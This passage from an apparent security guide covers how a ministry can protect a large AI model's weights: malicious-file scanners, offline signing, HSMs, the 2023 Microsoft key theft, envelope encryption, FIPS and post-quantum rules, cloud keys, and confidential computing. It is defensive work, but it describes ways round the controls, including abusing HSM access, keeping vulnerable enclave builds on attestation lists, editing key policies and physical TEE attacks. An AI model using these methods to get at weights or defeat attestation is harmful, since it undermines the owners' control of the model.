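| ModelScan | 69.5% | 0% | Could not scan | Missed every file |
| PickleScan | 98.4% | 22.8% | Could not scan | Flagged every file |
| Fickling | 99.6% | 99.4% | Could not scan | Could not scan |

Fickling flags nearly everything, so it would be useless as an automatic filter. ModelScan raised no false alarms on these files, but it could not read almost a third of them. A ministry that uses any scanner should reject files the scanner cannot read, because attackers will otherwise try to make their files unreadable to it.

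Qin and colleagues built a scanner, DITTO, which follows a file's loading instructions and considers how the file uses each function. It caught all 92 malicious models in their benchmark and wrongly flagged about 0.7% of the 959 harmless ones, compared with roughly 25% for PickleScan. But the researchers chose the attacks themselves, including one they had discovered, so DITTO may do worse against unpublished methods.

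Pickle scanners are not designed to find backdoors in a model's weights. Of the checks here, only the ministry's own tests of the model's behaviour might reveal one.

### Checking models on a disconnected network

The ministry's classified region can't contact Sigstore or download a vendor's latest certificate. For disconnected systems like this, Kliukovkin recommends ordinary keys or certificates with a private list of trusted ones. Sigstore's proof can be shipped with the model, so staff should also be able to check it offline, but they would have to bring in Sigstore's public keys and keep them up to date.

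A workable procedure for a new model would be:

1. Before the first delivery, staff obtain the vendor's certificate and confirm its hash through a separate contact. They carry it into the classified region together with the checking software.
2. On an isolated machine outside, they verify the signature, refuse unsafe file formats and test the model.
3. They copy the model onto a drive or send it through an approved one-way link.
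4. Inside, a different machine verifies the signature and every hash again, in case someone changed the files on the way.
5. The ministry adds the model to its register of approved versions and signs it with its own key, which it keeps in a hardware device. Servers inside load only models with that signature.

If the ministry signs models itself, the servers need to trust only one key, and staff can withdraw a model without waiting for its vendor. The servers must not start if a signature is missing, because an attacker who can replace a model can also delete the signature beside it.

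Staff can avoid most of the delay from hashing a large model by computing the hash during the download. In Kliukovkin's tests with a 140-gigabyte model, this added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, while hashing afterwards added 53%, or about 20 minutes. At the same speed, hashing the ministry's terabyte model after the download would take well over two hours.

An old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so an attacker could deliver it in place of the new one. The ministry's rules should therefore name the exact version that each server may load.

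Cancelling a stolen key is harder without a connection. Vendors and certificate authorities publish lists of *revoked* certificates, which customers should no longer accept, and staff have to carry these lists into the classified region. If they bring the lists in every Monday, a certificate revoked on Tuesday will still be accepted there for six days. The thief may also have had the key for much longer before anyone noticed, as in the theft of a Microsoft signing key. The ministry's register helps because it shows which models arrived before the theft.

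Until the vendor discovers the theft, a model signed with the stolen key will pass every signature check. The ministry can make this attack harder by asking a known contact at the vendor to confirm the manifest's hash, a 64-character string that is easy to read out over the phone. This won't reveal changes an attacker made to the master copy before the vendor signed it, because the two hashes will match.

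## Hardware security modules and customer-managed keys

The ministry's signatures and encryption are only as secure as their keys. An intruder who copied its signing key, for example, could approve a poisoned model for every server in the classified region. The ministry therefore keeps its most important keys in a *hardware security module* (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores and uses keys without releasing them.

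### What an HSM does

An HSM is a card inside a server or a separate box on the network. Cloud providers also rent out HSMs in their own data centres. The device generates keys from its own source of random numbers, so a key need never exist on another machine. Outside programs refer to the key only by name. To sign a model, the signing program sends the HSM the manifest and the key's name, and the HSM returns a signature.

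On an ordinary server, the key would sit in a file or in memory, where an administrator could copy it or a backup program could copy it by accident. When creating a key in an HSM, the owner can decide whether the device may ever export it, and can restrict any export to an encrypted copy for another HSM.

Many HSMs also have sensors that detect someone opening the case or drilling into it. Some also detect abnormal voltages and temperatures, which attackers use to make chips malfunction. If a sensor goes off, the device erases its keys, so a thief who carries it away can't extract them. A false alarm would also erase the keys, so the ministry needs a backup of them.

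### The theft of a Microsoft signing key

In May and June 2023, a Chinese espionage group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 broke into email accounts at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The group got in with a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016, according to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and industry experts that investigated major incidents.

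When someone logs in to Microsoft's email, an identity system issues a *token*, a small signed file that the mail servers accept as proof of who the user is. With the signing key, the group could create tokens for any user without a password. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts such as Hotmail, but a flaw in how the mail servers checked tokens let it work for company and government accounts too. This gave the group access to essentially any account on Microsoft's Exchange Online service.

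Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021. It rotated its consumer signing keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped after a rotation led to a major outage. It had no automatic alerts about the age of its keys, so the 2016 key still worked in 2023. The State Department discovered the intrusion with an alert it had built on a log that Microsoft sold only with its premium licences at the time.

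Microsoft never established how the group got the key. It investigated 46 hypotheses, including that an insider copied the key during its creation and that a quantum computer broke the cryptography. In September 2023 it published the theory that the key had leaked in a *crash dump*, a copy of memory that a computer saves when a program fails. It soon realised that it had found no crash dump containing the key, but it did not correct the account until March 2024.

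If Microsoft had generated the key inside an HSM, the device would have kept it out of crash dumps, stolen files and ordinary backups. Nobody knows how the key was stolen, so it is unclear whether this would have prevented the theft. An HSM would not have fixed the flaw in the mail servers. The Cyber Safety Review Board listed isolated key storage among several practices that would have helped, along with frequent automatic rotation, such as monthly, and separate keys for separate customers. It accepted that traditional HSMs may not cope with some very large systems, and wanted those systems to isolate keys by other means.

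Microsoft has since moved its token-signing keys into HSMs. Its *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024) describes a system that automatically generates, stores and rotates them there, for both its public cloud and its US government cloud. According to *Securing our future* (2025), Microsoft had also moved the service that signs consumer tokens onto machines with protected memory and was doing the same for the enterprise service. It says these changes address the routes it suspects the attackers used.

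A ministry that signs models can apply the same lessons on a smaller scale by using a different signing key for each network and replacing the keys on a fixed schedule. A stolen key will then work on only one network and for a limited time.

### What the FIPS 140-3 levels mean

Buyers can't easily test whether an HSM protects its keys, so governments rely on certificates. The main standard is FIPS 140-3, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes. Independent laboratories test each product, and NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security review the results. The standard covers any *cryptographic module*, which can be an HSM or only software, and it has four security levels.

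| Level | Who can operate the module | Physical protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone with access, because the standard does not require a login | Ordinary commercial components |
| 2 | People or programs that log in to a role, such as administrator | Seals or coatings that show signs of tampering |
| 3 | Individuals who log in under their own identity | A strong case, and a circuit that erases the keys if someone opens a cover |
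| 4 | Individuals who log in with more than one kind of proof | Sensors around the whole module that erase the keys on any intrusion, and protection against abnormal voltage and temperature |

The tests and paperwork also become more demanding. An overview by the testing company atsec (2019) lists functional testing at the lower levels and low-level testing of components at the higher ones, along with rules for secure delivery.

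Utimaco's *FIPS 140-3 Level 4 Is No Longer Just for Governments* argues that more organisations should buy Level 4 HSMs. Utimaco makes HSMs, and its own Level 4 candidate was still being validated when it published the page. The ministry's choice should depend mostly on where the device will be. Level 3 is reasonable in a guarded data centre, but Level 4 is easier to justify on a ship or at a forward base, where an enemy might capture the HSM and have months to attack it.

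A certificate shows that a module conforms to NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), but the standard itself states that conformance "is not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure". The standard also has no requirements on a module's supply chain or the ownership of its manufacturer, according to NIST's *Validated Modules*, so the buyer has to check both. An HSM comes from an outside supplier that also updates its firmware, so the ministry has to ask the same questions about it as about the AI chips.

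FIPS 140-3 is a standard for sensitive but unclassified information. Agencies may instead use modules approved for classified work. Commercial products on classified networks must also follow the National Security Agency's rules.

### The end of FIPS 140-2 certificates

Many HSMs in service are certified under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* gives 21 September 2026 as the last day for agencies to use these modules in new systems. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* schedules all FIPS 140-2 certificates to move to a Historical List the following day.

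Agencies may keep a module with a historical certificate in an existing system after assessing the risk themselves, and may buy more of them for that system. They may no longer use a module whose certificate NIST has revoked. A ministry that installed its HSMs in 2023 therefore did not have to replace them in September, but it should not choose the same model for a new AI system in December. The 2019 text of FIPS 140-3 ruled out using the Historical List for procurement, but NIST's current guidance, updated in June 2026, allows purchases for existing systems, and agencies should follow it.

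Having no validation certificate is much worse than having an old one. NIST regards unvalidated cryptography as giving no protection, so if an agency encrypts its model weights with an unvalidated product, they count as unencrypted for compliance purposes. The encryption may be good, but nobody independent has checked it.

Buyers also need to check the dates and version numbers on a FIPS 140-3 certificate. A normal certificate stays active for five years. In June 2024, to work through a backlog, NIST began issuing interim certificates that last two years, and the first of those two-year periods ended in mid-2026. Each certificate names the exact version tested, and an HSM with newer firmware may no longer match it. NIST suggests asking the vendor for a signed letter that states the certificate number, then comparing the letter with the public entry.

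### Encrypting a terabyte with 32 kilobytes of keys

HSMs are designed for short inputs such as keys and hashes, and passing the whole one-terabyte model through one could add hours each time a server loaded it. *Envelope encryption* avoids this delay by encrypting the data with one key and then encrypting that key with a second, better-guarded key.

Suppose the model consists of 1,000 files of one gigabyte each. The process has five steps:

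1. The ministry's software generates a random 32-byte *data key* for each file and encrypts the file with it.
2. The software sends the 1,000 data keys to the HSM, which encrypts, or *wraps*, each of them with a *master key* that stays inside the device.
3. The software stores each wrapped key beside its file and erases the plain data keys.
4. When a server needs to load the model, it sends the wrapped keys to the HSM.
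5. The HSM checks that the server may use the master key, unwraps the data keys and returns them. The server then decrypts the files itself.

The HSM unwraps 1,000 keys of 32 bytes each, or 32 kilobytes in total, and never handles the weights. The standard wrapping method adds eight bytes to each key, so the ministry stores 40 kilobytes of wrapped keys alongside a terabyte of encrypted files.

This also makes the master key quick to replace. The HSM unwraps the data keys with the old master key and wraps them again with the new one, without having to encrypt the terabyte of files again. However, a data key opens its file no matter which master key wrapped it, so if the ministry suspects that someone has copied data keys, it has to encrypt the files again with new ones. Old backups may also contain data keys wrapped with the old master key. Anyone who can still use that master key can read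 those backups, so the ministry should destroy the key once nothing depends on it.

With a separate key for each file, one leaked data key exposes a thousandth of the model, but the master key protects all of it. If the ministry deletes every copy of the master key, every encrypted copy of the model becomes unreadable, including those on disks already stolen, as long as the thief has no data keys. This helps when the ministry leaves a cloud region and can't check what the provider does with the old disks.

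### Using the HSM without stealing the key

An intruder who takes over a server with permission to call the HSM can get the data keys without having the master key. The intruder sends in the 1,000 wrapped keys and the HSM returns them unwrapped, as it does for the server when the model starts. Both requests come from the same machine with the same credentials, so the HSM can't distinguish them. With the data keys and a copy of the encrypted files, the intruder can decrypt the model anywhere, even after the ministry has discovered the break-in and replaced the master key.

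This is the main limit of HSMs, but the intruder is still worse off than a thief who has copied a master key from an ordinary file. The intruder has to make the calls while inside the network, and each call can leave a record. The thief could unwrap keys on a private computer for years without leaving any record on the ministry's systems.

The ministry can make misuse easier to notice by keeping legitimate calls rare. If a server normally restarts once a week, it needs 1,000 keys unwrapped a week. The ministry could limit that server to 1,000 a day and raise an alarm whenever calls arrive without a planned restart. The alarm would not catch an intruder who waited for a planned restart and then copied the data keys from the server's memory.

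The logs have to be kept long enough to be useful. Microsoft did not have the records to work out how or when its key was stolen. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud providers log all access to such keys and keep the logs while a key is in use and for at least two years after it expires. It suggested ten years or more for some of the most valuable logs. The ministry should send its HSM logs to a separate system, because an intruder who can call the HSM may also be able to delete records on the server.

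Keys also need protection after they leave the HSM or while a program is using them. Microsoft's plans for its own signing keys list storage in HSMs and protection in memory as separate tasks. The ministry can restrict which people and programs may call the HSM, and release keys only to machines that can prove what software they are running.

### Approval by several people

An intruder who can use the signing key could sign a poisoned model. The ministry rarely signs new models, so it can require several people to approve each one. For example, it could give smart cards to five officers and set the HSM to sign only when three of them insert their cards. One bribed officer couldn't approve a model, and the ministry could still sign models if two officers were away.

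If each officer is unavailable 10% of the time, a rule that requires all three officers would fail 27% of the time. A rule that requires any three of five would fail less than 1% of the time. The three-of-five rule also makes corruption less dangerous. If an attacker has a 1% chance of controlling any given officer, the chance of controlling at least three of the five is about one in 100,000.

These figures assume that the officers are independent, but they may not be. Five people in one office could all believe the same forged order, or all insert their cards at a trusted administrator's request without checking what they were signing. The ministry should choose officers from different units and have each of them compare the manifest's hash with one the vendor has confirmed.

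Approval by several people is too slow for ordinary use of the model, since a server that restarts at night would have to wait while three officers were woken. It makes more sense for signing models, exporting keys, deleting a master key and changing the list of machines that may call the HSM.

### Backing up the master key

If the only HSM fails, the ministry loses everything encrypted under its master key. It could get the base weights from the vendor again, but it would have to repeat the fine-tuning.

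The usual solution is a second HSM in another building. The first device encrypts the master key so that only the second can decrypt it, and the ministry transfers the encrypted copy. Alternatively, the HSM can divide the key into five shares on smart cards, any three of which can restore it. The cards should be in different places, and the ministry should practise restoring the key before an emergency.

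Each backup gives a thief another target. A second HSM with weaker rules would undo the protection of the first, so both should require the same approvals. When the ministry destroys an old key, it must also destroy the backups, because someone could restore the key from a forgotten set of cards.

### Preparing for quantum computers

A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which most digital signatures and key exchanges use today. The NSA does not know when such a machine will exist, but military systems and their secrets last for decades. *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (NSA, 2024) sets out the replacement algorithms, known as CNSA 2.0, for US national security systems, which include the classified networks at Level 6 and some of the unclassified systems at Level 5.

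| Task | CNSA 2.0 algorithm | What the ministry has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting files and wrapping data keys | AES with 256-bit keys | Nothing, if it already uses AES with 32-byte keys |
| Hashing model files | SHA-384 or SHA-512 | Manifests that use SHA-256 |
| Signing models | ML-DSA-87; also LMS or XMSS for software and firmware | RSA and elliptic-curve signatures |
| Agreeing on a key over a network | ML-KEM-1024 | RSA and elliptic-curve key exchange |

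Envelope encryption needs the least work, because quantum computers are much less effective against methods such as AES. Deliveries over a network are more exposed, because an eavesdropper could record an encrypted delivery today and decrypt it years later. A base model might be obsolete by then, but the government documents used for fine-tuning might still be secret. In the short term, two sites can use a shared AES key that a courier delivers to both. The NSA prefers this to unvalidated post-quantum algorithms, though it wants agencies to follow its guidance or consult it first.

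New purchases for national security systems must comply from 1 January 2027. By the end of 2030, agencies must phase out equipment that can't support the new algorithms, and by the end of 2031 the algorithms become mandatory. The NSA can make exceptions to each date. Slides by Stern (2026), which the National Cryptologic Foundation published in March, repeat this schedule.

An American agency that buys an HSM in January 2027 will therefore need a product with both a FIPS 140-3 certificate and support for CNSA 2.0. A module can meet FIPS 140-3 with older algorithms, so the agency should check that the certificate itself lists ML-DSA and ML-KEM. A vendor's promise to add them in a later firmware update is weaker assurance, because the new firmware will need validation too. NIST warned that buyers might find a limited selection of FIPS 140-3 modules for several years.

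Allied ministries can set their own rules, and the NSA says it is not dictating algorithms to anyone outside US national security systems. An ally that wants to exchange signed models with the United States will still need software that can check the new signatures.

LMS and XMSS signatures create a problem for backups. Each key is a large set of one-time keys, and the HSM must keep count of those it has used. Suppose the ministry backs up its HSM on Monday, when the device has used 40 keys, and signs five more models during the week. If the HSM fails on Friday and staff restore Monday's backup, the device will use key 41 again. Someone with both signatures may then be able to forge another. The NSA warns that backups must prevent such reuse. ML-DSA requires no such count, so it is probably the better choice for a ministry that signs models at more than one site.

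The NSA has not given general approval for *threshold signatures*, in which several devices each hold part of a private key and compute a signature together. The five-officer arrangement avoids this problem because a single HSM holds the whole key and produces an ordinary signature.

### Four ways to manage keys in a cloud

In a cloud region, the provider often owns the HSM. The ministry then has four main options, which differ in who controls the master key and where it is stored.

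| Arrangement | Who can decrypt stored data | How fast revocation takes effect | What happens if the key is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider-managed key | The provider's systems | The ministry can't revoke the key and has to ask the provider to delete the data | The data is lost unless the provider has a backup of the key |
| Customer-managed key in the provider's HSM | The provider's services, while the ministry allows it | New requests fail once the change has reached the provider's systems | The data is lost, unless the provider has a waiting period and the ministry cancels the deletion in time |
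| Imported key | The provider's services, while the ministry allows it, and anyone who steals the ministry's original key and the encrypted data | As for a customer-managed key; the ministry can also delete the provider's copy | The ministry can import the key again if it kept the original |
| Key held outside the provider | The provider's services, but only after the ministry's own HSM unwraps the data key | New requests fail as soon as the ministry's HSM refuses them | The data is lost, because the provider has no copy of the key |

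A provider-managed key protects the ministry against someone who steals a disk, but not against the provider. With a customer-managed key, the ministry can disable the key and has a record of each use. The ministry still relies on the provider to run the HSM properly and enforce the ministry's settings.

Importing a key is less secure than it sounds. The ministry knows how it generated the key and can take it to another provider, but a working copy remains in the first provider's HSM. The ministry must also guard its original, which is an additional copy.

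If the ministry keeps the key outside the cloud, the provider can't unwrap anything without the ministry's cooperation. But no server can load the model when the connection to the ministry's HSM fails. In the classified region, that HSM would have to be on the same classified network. This arrangement is most attractive to a ministry that uses a foreign provider and worries that the provider's government could demand the ministry's stored data. For an American agency in an American classified region, a customer-managed key is usually a better compromise.

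None of the four options gives instant revocation. Suppose the ministry disables its key at 9:00 because it suspects an intruder. A server that loaded the model at 8:00 still has the plain weights in memory and will keep answering queries. Another server may keep data keys for an hour to avoid repeated calls to the HSM, so it could load the model again until nearly 10:00. To stop the model at 9:00, the ministry has to shut down the servers as well. Microsoft had a similar problem with its stolen signing key. It invalidated the key on 24 June 2023 but also had to clear stored login data from other systems, which it did around 27 June, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board.

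An intruder who gains control of the ministry's key settings could also disable or delete the master key, putting the model out of action without touching the weights. A waiting period before deletion helps, as does requiring several officers to approve the deletion.

### What the ministry's key covers

In a hosted model service, a customer-managed key normally applies only to the ministry's own data, and only while that data is in storage.

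| Item | Can the ministry's key protect it? |
|---|---|
| Stored prompts and answers | Usually, if the service offers customer-managed keys for that storage |
| Fine-tuning documents | Usually |
| Fine-tuned weights | Usually, in storage |
| The vendor's base weights | Normally not, because the vendor or cloud provider encrypts them with its own key |
| Prompts, answers and weights in memory | No, because the chip needs them in readable form |

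A provider may support customer-managed keys for some features but not others, or offer them in its commercial regions before its government ones. The ministry should check the documentation for its own region and write a requirement for any missing support into the contract.

A prompt may also be copied to an error log, a search index or a temporary file. These copies are easy to overlook, and the service may encrypt them with the provider's key. Crash dumps deserve particular attention because a dump from a server running the model could contain both prompts and weights. Microsoft acknowledged that its old procedures would have allowed key material to leave the secure environment in a crash dump.

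### When the vendor and the ministry both need protection

The vendor of the one-terabyte model wants to stop the ministry, the integrator and the cloud provider from copying its weights, while the ministry wants to stop the vendor and the cloud provider from reading its data. If either side holds all the keys, the other has little protection beyond its contract.

Who should hold a key depends on the data it protects. The vendor has no claim to the prompts or the fine-tuning documents, so the ministry alone should control those keys. The vendor already has the master copy of the base weights, so the ministry doesn't need to keep them secret from it. The vendor could therefore hold the key for the weights, but it could then stop the ministry's model by refusing to unwrap the data keys.

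The fine-tuned weights are harder because they contain the vendor's work and possibly traces of government data. The vendor and the ministry could share control, so that the server can load the model only if both sides' HSMs supply their part of the key. For each file, each HSM supplies 32 random bytes. The server combines the two sets bit by bit to make the data key, writing 0 where the bits match and 1 where they differ. For example, 1010 from the vendor and 0110 from the ministry give 1100. Someone who knows only the vendor's 1010 learns nothing about the key, because all 16 possible four-bit keys remain equally likely.

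Fine-tuning sometimes produces an *adapter*, a small separate file of changes to the base model. The ministry and the vendor then don't need to share a key, because the ministry encrypts the adapter with its own key, the vendor encrypts the base weights, and the server loads both.

Shared control gives each side a veto, which the ministry may not be able to accept. A model it needs in wartime can't depend on an HSM in the vendor's commercial data centre, and the classified region has no connection to that data centre. The vendor could instead place its key in an HSM inside the region. This HSM would let the ministry's servers unwrap data keys, but would export the master key only with the approval of the vendor's card-holders.

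The vendor would then lose its remote off switch. A ministry administrator who can call the HSM could also request the data keys and decrypt the weights, just as an intruder with the same access could. The vendor would be relying on the ministry's access rules and logs, and on the contract.

No matter how the two sides divide the keys, whoever controls the server can still copy both the weights and the prompts from its memory. Protecting each side from the other would require confidential computing, with HSMs that release their keys only after the server proves it is running software both sides approved.

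## Protecting weights while a model runs

Encryption protects the one-terabyte model in storage, but once a server loads it, the chips need the weights in readable form. *Homomorphic encryption*, which computes on data without decrypting it, would remove that need, but according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), it can't yet handle the size and speed of AI models.

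With confidential computing, the weights still exist in readable form, but in fewer places, and the hardware prevents the server's own administrators from accessing those places.

### How a TEE isolates memory

A cloud server usually runs several *virtual machines*, simulated computers that share the same hardware. A program called a *hypervisor* controls them and can normally read all their memory. A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a part of a processor isolated from the machine's operating system and administrators. In Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the two designs that matter most for AI servers, the TEE contains a whole virtual machine.

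The processor encrypts the virtual machine's data before writing it to the memory modules and decrypts it when reading it back. The hypervisor never has the keys, so an administrator who copies the memory gets encrypted data. The processor also controls which virtual machine may use each block of memory and disables the debugging tools that would let someone pause a program and inspect its data.

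The software inside the TEE can still read everything in it. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* acknowledges that confidential computing does not fix flaws in the serving program and that the server's operator can still switch the model off.

### Extending the TEE to AI chips

The processor's TEE would be of little use if the weights then travelled to the AI chips (GPUs) in readable form, so NVIDIA's Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin GPUs have a confidential mode. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes two ways to connect them to the TEE. Usually, the processor puts encrypted data in a shared area of memory, the *bounce buffer*, and the GPU fetches and decrypts it. Anyone on the server can read the buffer, but only in encrypted form. A newer standard, TDISP, lets the GPU exchange data with the TEE directly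 over an encrypted link, but the processor and the GPU must both support it.

Sources disagree about whether weights stay encrypted in GPU memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) states that they do, while *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) states that they are unencrypted there. Verma and Drean are probably right, since Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe readable data in the accelerator's private memory. The protection comes from blocking outside access to that memory. GPU memory is also in the same package as the chip, which makes it much harder to tap than a removable memory module.

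| GPU generation | Links between GPUs in confidential mode | Largest protected group |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Not encrypted, though the hardware fences the GPUs off as a group | 8 GPUs |
| Blackwell | Encrypted | 8 GPUs |
| Rubin | Encrypted | 72 GPUs and 36 processors in one rack |

A Blackwell B200 has about 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so the ministry's model needs at least six of them and would normally run on a server with eight. The GPUs exchange partial results over the links between them for every word the model produces. If the ministry is worried about someone tapping those links, it should choose Blackwell or Rubin. VentureBeat reported that the Rubin rack, which NVIDIA announced in January 2026, is the first to protect processors, GPUs and the links between them across a whole rack.

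### From startup to key release

Encrypted memory does not tell the ministry which program is inside the TEE. An intruder could start a TEE containing a program that copies the weights out. *Attestation* is signed evidence from the hardware of which software it is running, and the ministry can make its HSM release the model's keys only to a server that provides the right evidence. The process has six steps:

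1. **Startup.** The server starts the protected virtual machine and puts the GPUs into confidential mode. The GPUs run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.
2. **Measurement.** The processor hashes the virtual machine's software as it loads. The GPU records its own firmware and settings in a similar way. These records are called *measurements*.
3. **Signed reports.** Software in the TEE creates a temporary pair of keys. The processor signs a report containing the measurements and the temporary public key, and the GPU signs a report of its own.
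4. **Policy check.** A *verifier*, a program outside the TEE, checks that the signatures come from genuine chips and compares the measurements with a list of approved *reference values*.
5. **Key release.** If everything matches, the ministry's key service asks the HSM to unwrap the data keys. It encrypts them with the temporary public key, so only that TEE can open them.
6. **Decryption.** The TEE decrypts the weights and sends them to the GPUs over the encrypted link.

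The server normally performs attestation once, when it starts. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* points out that this adds no delay to individual queries. But a report produced at startup can't show whether someone took over the serving program later.

### What the verifier compares

The verifier checks only whether the evidence matches the list, not whether the software is safe, so a mistake in the list can make the whole arrangement ineffective.

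| Evidence | Reference value | What happens if the value is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the virtual machine's software | Hash of the build that the ministry approved | If staff took the hash from a tampered build, the attacker's program gets the keys |
| Version of the processor's firmware | Oldest version the ministry accepts | If the limit is too low, a server with a known flaw gets the keys |
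| GPU firmware and settings | NVIDIA's manifest of known-good values | If the manifest is out of date, good servers may fail the check after an update |
| Debugging mode | Off | If the policy allows debugging, an administrator may be able to read the weights |

It is easy to forget to remove old entries from the list. Suppose the ministry replaces its serving program because of a security flaw but leaves the old program's hash on the list. An intruder can start the old version, pass attestation, and then use the flaw to take the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" (*enclave* is another name for a TEE).

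Anyone who can edit the list or the key service's policy can effectively decrypt the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over a vendor's administrator account at Amazon Web Services. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in storage, edits the key policy to grant access, and decrypts them without attacking the TEE. The ministry should therefore require several officers to approve changes to the policy, as it does for signing a model.

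The classified region also needs its own verifier, because its servers can't reach the verification services that NVIDIA and Intel offer over the internet. Staff would have to carry in new reference values and lists of revoked certificates.

Attestation identifies the software but not necessarily the machine at the other end of a connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that a client could check a genuine server and then unknowingly send its data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected products including the system Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp. On a closed network, the ministry can reduce the risk by controlling which machines can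 connect.

### The vendor, the ministry and the cloud provider

Pattern Labs, an AI security company, and Anthropic wrote their paper for situations in which the model's owner, the data's owner and the service provider do not fully trust one another. In the ministry's case, these are the vendor, the ministry and the cloud provider. The design assumes that an attacker controls everything outside the TEE, and treats each party as a possible attacker against the other two.

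All three therefore have to trust the program inside the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a simple program that loads a model, runs it and does nothing else with the weights or prompts. It should contain no secrets, because anyone who obtains a copy can reverse-engineer it. All parties should be able to read its source code. One of them builds it, and the others repeat the build and compare hashes, which is practical for a program this small. The program should include as little outside code as possible, since a malicious package like LiteLLM 1.82.7 would run in the same TEE as the decrypted weights.

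To keep prompts hidden from the cloud provider, the ministry's own software checks the TEE's report and encrypts each prompt so that only the TEE can read it. If the provider instead decrypts prompts before forwarding them to the TEE, the vendor's weights are still protected, but the provider can read the ministry's prompts.

The key service could be in any of three places, each with a drawback:

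- The cloud provider's own key service is the most convenient, but the provider, or someone who takes over the customer's account, could get around its policy.
- A key service on the model owner's machine avoids this, but the owner has to build it securely and protect its connection to the TEE.
- If the key service runs inside the TEE, the key never leaves it. RAND's SL4 and SL5 effectively require this, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic. But some TEEs have no permanent storage, so the key may exist only in the memory of a machine that must never be switched off.

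An HSM inside the classified region is similar to the second arrangement but has no external connection. It is a sensible choice for most ministries, though it falls short of what RAND asks for at SL4. For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

Their paper separates *systemic* risks, which come from the chips, the hypervisor and the cryptography, from *introduced* risks, such as a loose key policy or a server left in debugging mode. The ministry can fix the introduced risks itself, but it has to wait for the manufacturer to fix most systemic ones. The paper covers only the running of a model, so the protections it describes would not stop someone from stealing the weights from an unencrypted backup on the vendor's network.

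### How much slower models run

The performance overhead of confidential computing has become acceptable for running large models since RAND's cautious assessment in 2024, provided that the serving software supports it properly. The table gives measurements from Asad and Grunseid, Verma and Drean, and NVIDIA, all taken with confidential mode on and off.

| Hardware | Model and workload | Effect of confidential mode | Source |
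|---|---|---|---|
| 8 B200 GPUs | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), 32 simultaneous requests, 1,024 tokens in and 2,048 out | About 3% less output | Asad and Grunseid |
| 8 B200 GPUs | The same, but with 256 tokens out | 14% less output | Asad and Grunseid |
| 1 B200 GPU | Qwen3-8B, 16 to 64 simultaneous requests, unmodified serving software | 34% to 39% less output | Asad and Grunseid |
| HGX B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B, 4 to 256 simultaneous requests | 1.0% to 7.5% less output | NVIDIA |
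| 8 B200 GPUs | Training a model with 41 billion parameters | Each step takes 13% longer | Asad and Grunseid |
| 8 B300 GPUs | Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B | 21% slower for all weights, 30% for an adapter | Verma and Drean |
| 8 H200 GPUs | Fine-tuning Gemma 4 31B | 18% slower for all weights, 32% for an adapter | Verma and Drean |

In confidential mode, the GPU's arithmetic runs at almost full speed, and the delays come from sending data and commands across encrypted links. After each token, for example, the serving program has to read the result back from the GPU. It normally does this in the background, but in confidential mode unmodified software may stop and wait. When Asad and Grunseid applied patches that moved the waiting to a separate part of the program, the performance loss on a single GPU running Qwen2.5-72B fell to a median of 1.2% across ten request sizes. Verma and Drean found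 a similar contrast. Delays between tokens were about 1% longer in adapted software, but from 30% to over 100% longer in vLLM, a popular serving program that lacked those changes.

A ministry that would otherwise need 100 servers needs 103 at a 3% loss and 164 at a 39% loss, so it should test its own serving software before it buys hardware.

Training slows down more because the GPUs constantly exchange results. Training an adapter takes less computation overall than changing all the weights, but it does less calculation per step, so the delays take up a larger share of the time. Based on the B300 figures, a ten-day adapter job would take about 14 days.

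All three sources have a commercial interest in the results. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, Verma and Drean work for Tinfoil, which runs models in TEEs, and NVIDIA makes the chips. NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal performance, but its own results reached that level in only two of 14 settings. Still, the tests consistently show that well-adapted software loses only a few per cent of performance when serving a model. None of the tests covered work spread over many servers. Asad and Grunseid note that confidential mode blocks the fast network route between GPUs in different servers, so the 13% figure is not a reliable guide to how much it would slow a frontier training run on thousands of chips.

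### Physical attacks on TEEs

Researchers showed several times in 2025 and 2026 that an attacker with physical access to a server can tamper with its trusted execution environments (TEEs) by installing cheap devices at the memory modules. These attacks disprove a vendor's claim, repeated in RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, that TEEs are "tamper-proof against physical access".

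| Attack | Systems affected | Result | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with older DDR4 memory | Reads or changes protected data on Intel; plants backdoors in protected virtual machines on AMD | Limited physical access, for instance by an insider |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel TDX and SGX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with current DDR5 memory | Extracts secret keys, including some that sign attestation reports | Physical access, with equipment costing under $1,000 |
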